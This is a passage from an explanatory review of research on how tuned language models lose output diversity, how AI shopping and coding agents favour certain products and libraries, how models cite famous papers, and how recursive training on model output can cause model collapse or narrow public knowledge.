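For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, nearly all of the loss of variety came during fine-tuning, probably in large part because its example answers came from only two other AI models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of examples and lost more in preference tuning. Typicality bias may therefore matter a lot for some models and very little for others, depending on what they learned earlier.

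A small set of training examples can produce very specific patterns in a model's writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock story pattern, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of an open model.

Losing variety can also be an improvement, because some of that variety is mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the range of stories had shrunk by about 63%. Someone who reads only one story would probably prefer a tuned model's.

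*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also give more varied answers than the data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Asking for several answers at once

If tuned models still contain much of the lost variety, a different prompt might recover it. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. In one example, a model told the same joke about coffee all five times it was asked for one, but gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, the method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

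The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for many answers and found that the method did about as well or worse. On one set of questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid possibilities with the plain request and 87% with the probabilities. Similarly, Kirsten and colleagues got many more names just by asking for ten at once.

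### Similar answers from different companies

Someone who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps less if both give the same answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They represented each answer's meaning as an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

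Some answers from different models shared wording. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so that example is little evidence that models from different companies give similar answers.

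Random pairs are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that such answers have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. For example, an answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief would still score far above a random pair. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that random pairs only show the scale and are not a matched baseline.

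The effect was smaller in the better comparison, but it was still there. Of the pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The share was two to three times as high among all pairs of answers to the same request.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 90% of answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of answers from 15 newer ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so the example exaggerates how little answers vary in general.

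People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. To find out, researchers need to know how often people choose the river when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

Other tests compare models with people. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite NoveltyBench, a benchmark on which even leading models gave much less varied answers than people did. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the size of this gap depends on the task.

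Models can also share odd preferences that are harder to attribute to human habit. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from three families a creativity test that involves listing unrelated words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three families.

The agreement is far from complete, though. In the test by Kirsten and colleagues, Google's Gemini models consistently proved one theorem by induction, while OpenAI's used a more general theorem by Euler. Each family kept to one approach, so a student who consulted both would have seen two proofs.

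### What happens to people's own work

Narrow answers matter more if people copy them into their own writing. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes this result and another from the same year, in which Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with OpenAI's InstructGPT produced less varied content.

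Later research extends the finding to other kinds of work. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and others in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites newer evidence of the same effect when groups generate ideas. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) points to declines in the variety of words and ideas in AI-assisted writing outside the laboratory. The evidence includes a comparison of online-course essays from before and after language models became available.

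The before-and-after comparison is the weakest of these, because courses and students also change over time. The experiments provide better evidence of cause, but the early ones used models that are several generations old. The claims in models' answers have become more diverse, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large with current models.

In the story experiment, each writer gains from using AI because the story gets better ratings, but readers of the whole collection find more repetition. An editor filling an anthology may therefore see a problem that no single author would notice.

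How much a model narrows a body of writing depends on how many people accept its suggestions and what they would have written otherwise. Suppose 30 out of 100 poets would compare time to a river without help, and a model suggests the river 80% of the time. If half the poets take whatever it suggests, the expected number of river poems rises from 30 to 55. If 80 of the poets would have chosen the river anyway, the expected number stays at 80. The missing human baseline is therefore as important for predicting the effect on culture as for judging the models.

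### Whether standard forms help ideas travel

Some standardisation could be useful. Ghafouri argues that AI models turn each field's specialist language into standard forms that outsiders can understand and combine. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI suggests a compound to Alzheimer's researchers, who notice that it shares a chemical group with a compound the AI suggested for cancer. The researchers can see a link between the two diseases because both descriptions use the same terms.

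Ghafouri expects variety to fall at first and then recover as people combine ideas from different fields. The recovery depends on people selecting and reworking what the models produce. If they accept it unchanged, variety keeps falling. Too much uniformity would also prevent a recovery, because too few different ideas would be left to combine.

The paper has only indirect evidence for the recovery. It has no data of its own and relies on earlier research in which AI helped to connect distant ideas, and on historical comparisons such as the role of printing in the Scientific Revolution. These show that standard forms can help people combine ideas, but not that language models have had this effect on a whole field.

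The argument also works best if models standardise the form of ideas and leave their content varied. Laboratories can compare results more easily if they use the same units, but they learn little from each other if they always run the same experiment. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Olmo 3. On story prompts, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

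Ghafouri's prediction would be wrong if variety fell and never recovered. But Ghafouri gives no general figure for how long recovery should take, and expects it to be slower in fields such as medicine and law than in the visual arts. The declines researchers have measured so far therefore fit both Ghafouri's prediction and the pessimists'.

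## When an AI agent makes the choice itself

A chatbot that recommends three running shoes leaves the decision to the buyer, who can still look up a fourth. An agent that buys the shoes makes that decision itself, so a preference in the model leads directly to a sale. Similarly, a coding agent's choice of software ends up in a working program, and a writing assistant's choice of references can end up in a published paper. Both may then become training data for later models.

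When many people use the same agent, the same decision rule also governs all their choices. Suppose 1,000 shoppers choose between two nearly identical kettles. If they judge for themselves, small differences in taste might lead 550 to buy kettle A and 450 to buy kettle B. If they all use an agent that rates A slightly higher and always buys the product it rates best, A gets all 1,000 sales. If an update then reverses the ratings, B gets all 1,000. Shared agents can therefore make a market more concentrated and less stable, whether or not A was already the market leader.

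### What shopping agents respond to

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site to find out what sways AI agents (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Each page showed eight products from one of eight categories, such as toothpaste or mousepads. An agent looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one product, without being told what the buyer wanted. The researchers made about 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the researchers' estimates.

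| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

Position also mattered a great deal, as it does for people. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

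Position may matter less when one option is clearly best. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on choices with a right answer, and changing the position shifted Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of newer AI shopping agents, still found a strong preference for whichever option came first.

Of all these effects, the one for reviews helps incumbents most directly, because products that have sold well usually have more of them. Allouah and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of buying a product is proportional to a weight, and part of that weight is

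$$(\text{number of reviews})^{\beta}$$

This has the same form as the urn model, with $\beta$ in place of the exponent $g$. The estimated $\beta$ is 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. All are below 1, so if reviews grow in proportion to sales, an early lucky lead should fade. But reviews would still widen the better product's advantage. A product 20% more appealing than its only rival would get 55% of sales if reviews had no effect, 58% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% with GPT-4.1.

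That calculation leaves out the platform's influence. If a shop puts its bestsellers in the top row and labels them "Overall Pick", past sales help a product in three ways, and the combined effect could make an early lead permanent.

The agents often bought only a few of the eight products and never bought some of the others. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers on the same pages, so their results don't show whether agents concentrate their purchases more than people do.

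### When the model changes

If agents simply favoured incumbents, they should choose the same brands whichever model they use. Allouah and colleagues could test this when Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash during their research. They gave both models the same products at the same prices and varied only the products' positions.

The bestseller changed in several categories. The most popular office lamp went from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The older AI model had been slightly less likely to pick products in the top row, while the new one was more likely to.

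Incumbency does not easily explain these swings, since no brand had become more or less famous in the meantime. But the swings do not necessarily help newcomers. Cottonelle and Angel Soft are both long-established American brands, so in that category one incumbent replaced another.

Sellers can also shift an agent's choices. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the sales figures for each page and asked it to improve one product's title without inventing any features. The retitled products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which agent was buying. Three-quarters of the tests showed no clear change, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points. Monaco and colleagues found almost no benefit from rewriting product pages, perhaps because their rewriter changed only the style. GPT-4.1 had sales figures to work from and could move features such as "non-slip" to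 the front of the title.

### Comparing hundreds of offers

Agents could help small businesses by considering more options than people do. A person might check three restaurants, but an agent can message a hundred and ask each about its menu and prices.

Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, question them and pay. Other agents answered for the businesses, which were invented restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced business that met every requirement, such as particular dishes and outdoor seating.

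When the search gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists reduced customers' total benefit, meaning the value of the orders that met their needs minus what they paid. With 100 search results instead of three, it fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

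The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. When Bansal and colleagues had three identical businesses make offers, the first won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. In many cases the third almost never won. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. This differs from what Allouah and colleagues found, perhaps because the agents in Bansal's study could talk to several businesses before deciding, while Allouah's shopping agents chose straight from the page.

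A bias towards the first offer rewards speed. That could favour large companies with better systems, but a small restaurant with an automated agent might answer just as fast. The invented businesses had no reputations, so the experiment cannot show whether well-known businesses would have won more often. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and agents that reason for longer may compare offers more carefully.

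A carrier that AI agents favour can lose its lead as its price rises. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a month in a freight market where language models chose the carriers. With GPT, business became more concentrated as the model was given more candidates, but with Claude it did not. In one run, the first day's favourite raised its price as demand grew, reached the maximum allowed price by day 13 and then lost most of its share. Slower price changes delayed this decline but did not prevent it. The market can therefore stay concentrated while the leader changes.

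### Software that stays in place

The choice of a software library (a package of ready-made code) lasts longer than the choice of an everyday product such as toothpaste, because replacing a library later can mean rewriting much of the program built on it. The finished code may also become training data, which would give the next model more examples of the same library.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models strongly preferred established tools. Across 525 Python tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. For web servers, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative that was gaining users faster. No model used Polars,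 a fast-growing rival to the data library pandas.

The models often did not use the programming language they recommended. Twist and colleagues described five projects that needed high speed or close control of the computer, for which Python is usually a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When the researchers asked which language would be best, the model's top recommendation matched the language it mostly used in only seven of the 40. The models could apparently identify better options but often defaulted to familiar languages when writing code.

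These were models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working on isolated tasks. In a follow-up, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) made to real projects by five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range in the earlier research.

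Much of that variety probably came from people's choices, though. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to a project, so the agents presumably used mostly libraries that the project already had. This makes agents less of a threat to a niche library that is already in use, but it gives a new library few chances to be adopted. New projects, where the agent has to choose the libraries, are therefore the most informative cases.

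Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests, such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), without naming a tool. It chose GitHub Actions for 94% of automated testing and release tasks and Stripe for 91% of payment tasks. In a later edition, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions for every testing and release task and Stripe for every payment task.

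Other leaders did badly with Fable 5, which chose Drizzle over the better-known database tool Prisma by 13 to 1 and never chose LaunchDarkly, the established company for feature flags. The winner changed in six of the 19 categories Amplifying compared between editions. Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 21% of cases, up from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amplifying's explanation is that a capable model can easily replace a simple product, but not a payment network.

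Even so, an incumbent may get the business later. Fable 5 wrote its own cache (a temporary store that speeds up a program) 16 times, and each time it left a note naming Redis, the established product, as the eventual replacement.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have training data that ends in the same month. In the cases both answered, they agreed on whether to use an outside product 95% of the time, but on the exact tool only 80% of the time. Brand choice can therefore vary even between two models from the same company. The samples are small, with three runs per project, and Amplifying, which sells this kind of measurement to software companies, benefits from the impression that rankings are always changing.

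### References to famous papers

The best evidence that models favour incumbents comes from scientific references. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the details of 10,000 published papers and asked it to suggest, from memory, as many references as each paper had. Only about 43% of its 274,951 suggestions matched a real publication. About 90% of the matching references were among the most cited 10% of their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

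A model may reproduce references to famous papers more accurately, so that its obscure references are the ones that don't exist. To check this, Algaba and colleagues compared the model's references with an equal number of each paper's most highly cited human references. The model's references still had more citations. But the model reduced one human bias by citing the authors' earlier work less often than they had.

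Newer models show a similar pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models. The real papers they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the papers people cite are also more famous than the typical paper. The human reference lists that Algaba and colleagues used are a better baseline.

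Invented references can add to a famous scholar's standing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. It also finds that these references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. Once published, the references become part of the record that people and AI systems search.

### Favourites without fame

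To separate a model's own preferences from the effect of fame, researchers have to hide how well known each paper is. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique. All had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short articles. For each article, a model saw 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and could cite up to ten.

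The models still favoured a few papers. The 12 most cited papers got 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected by chance. Depending on the model, two to 20 papers got no citations, although each had appeared about 30 times. In trials without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear favourites. A mild preference may therefore matter little in a long list but a lot when an agent has to pick one product.

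Eight experts chose from the same lists for 53 of the articles, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance. One expert did 41 of the 53, so this is a small sample of human judgement. Still, the result suggests that the models were not just picking the papers any specialist would consider most relevant.

The models favoured papers on core methods and neglected applied work. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when Alemohammad and colleagues had the titles and abstracts reworded, so it was responding to the content rather than to familiar phrases. The source of the preference is still unclear. The models may have learned from existing papers which kinds of work get cited, in which case hiding the names removes only part of the incumbents' advantage. Or they may share a standard for good papers that has little to do with past citations.

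The preference was largely the same across companies. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged about 0.7, and was nearly as high for models from different companies as for models from the same one. Spreading use equally across all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best combination, which used only the three models with the weakest preferences, removed about 45%. A researcher who switches to another company's assistant will therefore get a somewhat different list that is missing much the same kinds of paper.

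## What happens when models are trained on model output

AI agents now write code, product pages and reference lists that can become training data for later models. If each model leaves out a few rare items, the losses could add up from one generation to the next. Repeated training on model output first removes rare content and later damages quality, which researchers call model collapse. It occurs reliably in small experiments when researchers discard the human data, but it is much milder when they keep that data.

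### Two calculations

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, and each has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a particular small shoemaker. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the next model only copies the frequencies in those sentences, it gives the shoemaker a probability of zero and can never mention it again. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general formula. An item with probability $p$ is missing from a sample of $M$ with probability

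$$(1-p)^M$$

A brand that is ten times as common is missing from only about one in 23,000 such samples. The small shoemaker may survive the first generation, but it faces a similar risk in every later one. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

The other calculation concerns a quantity that varies around an average, such as the length of a story. Suppose each model fits a normal distribution (the bell curve) to 100 samples from the previous model, then produces 100 new samples for the next. The variance, which measures spread, comes out slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one. After $t$ generations with $n$ samples each, the expected variance is

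$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 samples per generation, the variance shrinks by 1% each generation and falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. If the average has not moved, values more than two original standard deviations from it then make up about 0.1% of the output, down from 4.6%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs with growing variance offset the rest. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value.

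Larger samples slow the loss considerably. With 1,000 samples per generation, 90% of the expected variance is left after 100 generations.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They prove that the variance in the bell-curve example reaches zero with probability 1 if the process continues forever, even with the corrected calculation.

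They also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, split them into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

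The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text without any of the original data then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

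In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a muddled passage about architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Later generations of the model produced more of the text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that the original would almost never have produced. Collapse can therefore add errors while it removes variety, so a wider range of output does not always mean that a model has avoided collapse.

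The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Rare text could therefore disappear in the experiment both by chance and because beam search selects for more likely text.

### Keeping the old data

In the main version of that experiment, generated text replaced the human text entirely, whereas on the web, new pages are mostly added to old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by training small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models' error on the original kind of story rose steadily when the stories from each generation of models replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

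They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_n = \begin{cases} E_1 \times n & \text{if new data replace old} \\[4pt] E_1 \times \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} & \text{if new data join old} \end{cases}$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the old data, but only 1.63 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.645) times the first model's, because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives and adds only $1/i^2$ times the first model's error.

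Dataset size does not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with an equally large amount of purely synthetic data, the error grew more slowly but still without limit.

A limit on the average error does not guarantee that rare content survives. A further test used image models trained on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories largely disappeared. The error also rose slowly in this test. The loss of accessories is more relevant to concerns about niche products and minority views than the average error is.

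Researchers also mean different things by "collapse". *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that popular predictions of catastrophe rest on a misreading of the evidence. Accumulation prevents collapse if the term means ever-growing error, but the face models had partly collapsed if it means the loss of rare content.

### Bad luck and favouritism

Accumulating training data works much like the urn model of cumulative advantage, because the original balls stay in the urn. Replacing the data each time is like emptying the urn after every round and refilling it with copies of the balls just drawn, so a colour that isn't drawn in one round can never return.

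Both processes repeatedly sample from their own past, but neither favours popular items on average. Riis proves that a rare word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. The small shoemaker has a 37% chance of disappearing from the 1,000 sentences, but when it appears, it appears 1.6 times on average, which balances the loss. Shumailov and colleagues show that if replacement continues until one item is left, each item's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so a brand with 60% of mentions has a 60% chance and a brand with 0.1% has a 0.1% chance.

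Cumulative advantage in the stronger sense, with an exponent above 1 in the urn model, raises the leader's expected share. A language model's settings can produce this effect. A temperature of 0.5 works like an exponent of 2, so a brand with 60% of mentions against a rival's 40% rises to 96% after three generations, even without any luck. Preference tuning can add to the effect, as can decoding cutoffs, which *A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists among the causes of collapse.

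More data helps with only one of these problems. The small shoemaker would almost certainly appear in a sample of a million sentences. But if every model exaggerates the leader's share, a larger sample reproduces the exaggeration more precisely.

### How much human text is enough

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that recursive training behaves differently in the long run if an external source contributes samples, however few.

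Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, works out how much diversity remains, using the mathematics of inheritance in small populations. Here diversity means the chance that two random draws are different items. If each generation trains on $m$ verified human samples and a much larger number of generated ones, it settles at about

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the diversity in the human data. The number of human samples matters, but their share of the training set does not. This formula assumes that the models copy frequencies without favouring popular items.

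The table adds the chance that an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears at least once among the human samples:

| Human samples per generation | Diversity kept | Chance that the rare item appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Ten human samples preserve almost all of the measured diversity but barely protect the rare item. The measure depends mainly on common items, so it can stay high while many niche ones disappear. Gilestro's rule of thumb is that protecting an item of frequency $p$ takes at least about $1/p$ human samples in every generation.

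The samples also have to cover the right subjects. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the human data on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount across all ten preserved 7%.

Trained networks needed somewhat more human data than the formula suggests. An image generator trained only on its own pictures of handwritten digits went from producing thirty kinds of image to producing one within fifteen generations. When about 10% of its training data was real, it kept all thirty. The simple copying model needed only about 5% in a comparable test, and Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's tendency to favour its most common outputs.

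Other theorists are less optimistic about mixed data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds a similar limit and attributes part of it to the difference between the real relationship between inputs and outputs and the one in the synthetic data.

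Suppose the true average of some quantity is 0, but a model's output averages 1. If 10% of the data comes from the model, the estimate settles at 0.1, however much data there is. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop growing without falling to zero. A 0.1% share of synthetic data may therefore keep the error above zero but do very little practical harm.

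### What filtering keeps

Developers can also select which generated text to train on, and the effect depends on how they select it. Riis compares two rules for what enters the public record. If the rule reflects what is already common, the text gradually loses any structure beyond short, familiar patterns. If it rewards correctness, quality or novelty, deeper structure can survive. Programs and mathematical proofs suit the second rule because a computer can check whether they work, but it is much harder to check whether an essay contains a worthwhile minority view.

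Even a useful filter can reduce variety. Riis trained a very simple text generator on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and selected words that would let it continue without reaching unfamiliar combinations. The text stayed coherent for longer but became more repetitive.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that selecting training images by entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, improved both the quality of image generators' output and their ability to produce something new. But *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well filtering prevents collapse. Its theory also implies that accumulating data cannot make models better from one generation to the next.

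Filtering training data can also narrow a model's output. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) presents a model in which people with unusual preferences keep the output varied in the long run. Aggressive filtering that removes their preferences from the training data could therefore push the system towards collapse.

### When people settle for the common view

Public knowledge could narrow even if AI models did not deteriorate. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a process in which people rely on AI for common knowledge because it is easier to get that way, and gradually become less aware of other knowledge.

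Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, people can pay full price to sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples, smoothed into a curve. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they learn from earlier rounds which option pays better. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know.

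The simulation measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

That number depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. By default, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is about 42% of the curve. The effect was minimal when it omitted only what was more than two standard deviations away, or about 5%. Researchers have found that current AI models' answers cover a narrower range than web pages do, but nobody has converted such measurements into a cutoff for this model.

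The narrowing also worsens over time only if new generations mistake the existing range of knowledge for all there is. Otherwise, the range shrinks at its edges and then stays stable. People can also resist the narrowing if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become more valuable. For example, a historian who finds that everyone has read the same AI summary has more reason to visit the archive.

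*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people's willingness to check also matters. The simulation extends Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because too few people still learn for themselves. Adding an AI system that tracked the population's average did not remove the paradox, but it disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

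Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, propose a different mechanism. When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to shared general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so shared knowledge can shrink even if the advice is not biased towards common ideas. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people cut their effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend.

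### Several models instead of one

If one model loses a rare item, another may still have it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether using several models slows collapse. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and generated new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it again and repeated the process for ten rounds.

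A single model did best at first because it had the most data. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest perplexity with both OPT-125m and the similar-sized GPT-2. Sixteen models started badly but improved over time. With the 350-million-parameter version of OPT, sixteen did best over the ten rounds. No number of models was therefore best in general, and having more models helped more when the process ran for longer.

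Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most. This narrowed the gap, although the larger groups kept their long-run advantage.

Diversity may not explain all of that advantage. Each of the 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of the text, so it also learned less from bad data once quality had fallen. Hodel and West include this in their explanation but report that the amount of data cannot account for the whole effect. They measured how well each model predicted real text, not how many different ideas the group produced.

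The protection also depends on the models losing different things. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of $N$ models still has a rare item, if each has it with probability $q$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$:

$$\rho q + (1-\rho)\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

If each of four models has a 50% chance of keeping a given item, at least one keeps it 94% of the time when their losses are independent, but only 59% when the correlation between losses is 0.8. The leading companies train their models on much of the same web data, and the models often give similar answers, so using several of them probably offers less protection than using the same number of independent models.

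### AI text on the web

Late collapse seems unlikely in commercial models, because developers still have the human text written before chatbots existed. The range of claims in models' answers has also generally widened, at least up to 2025. The loss of rare content is a more realistic concern, and it depends partly on how much AI text enters the training data.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with under five a year in the previous two years.

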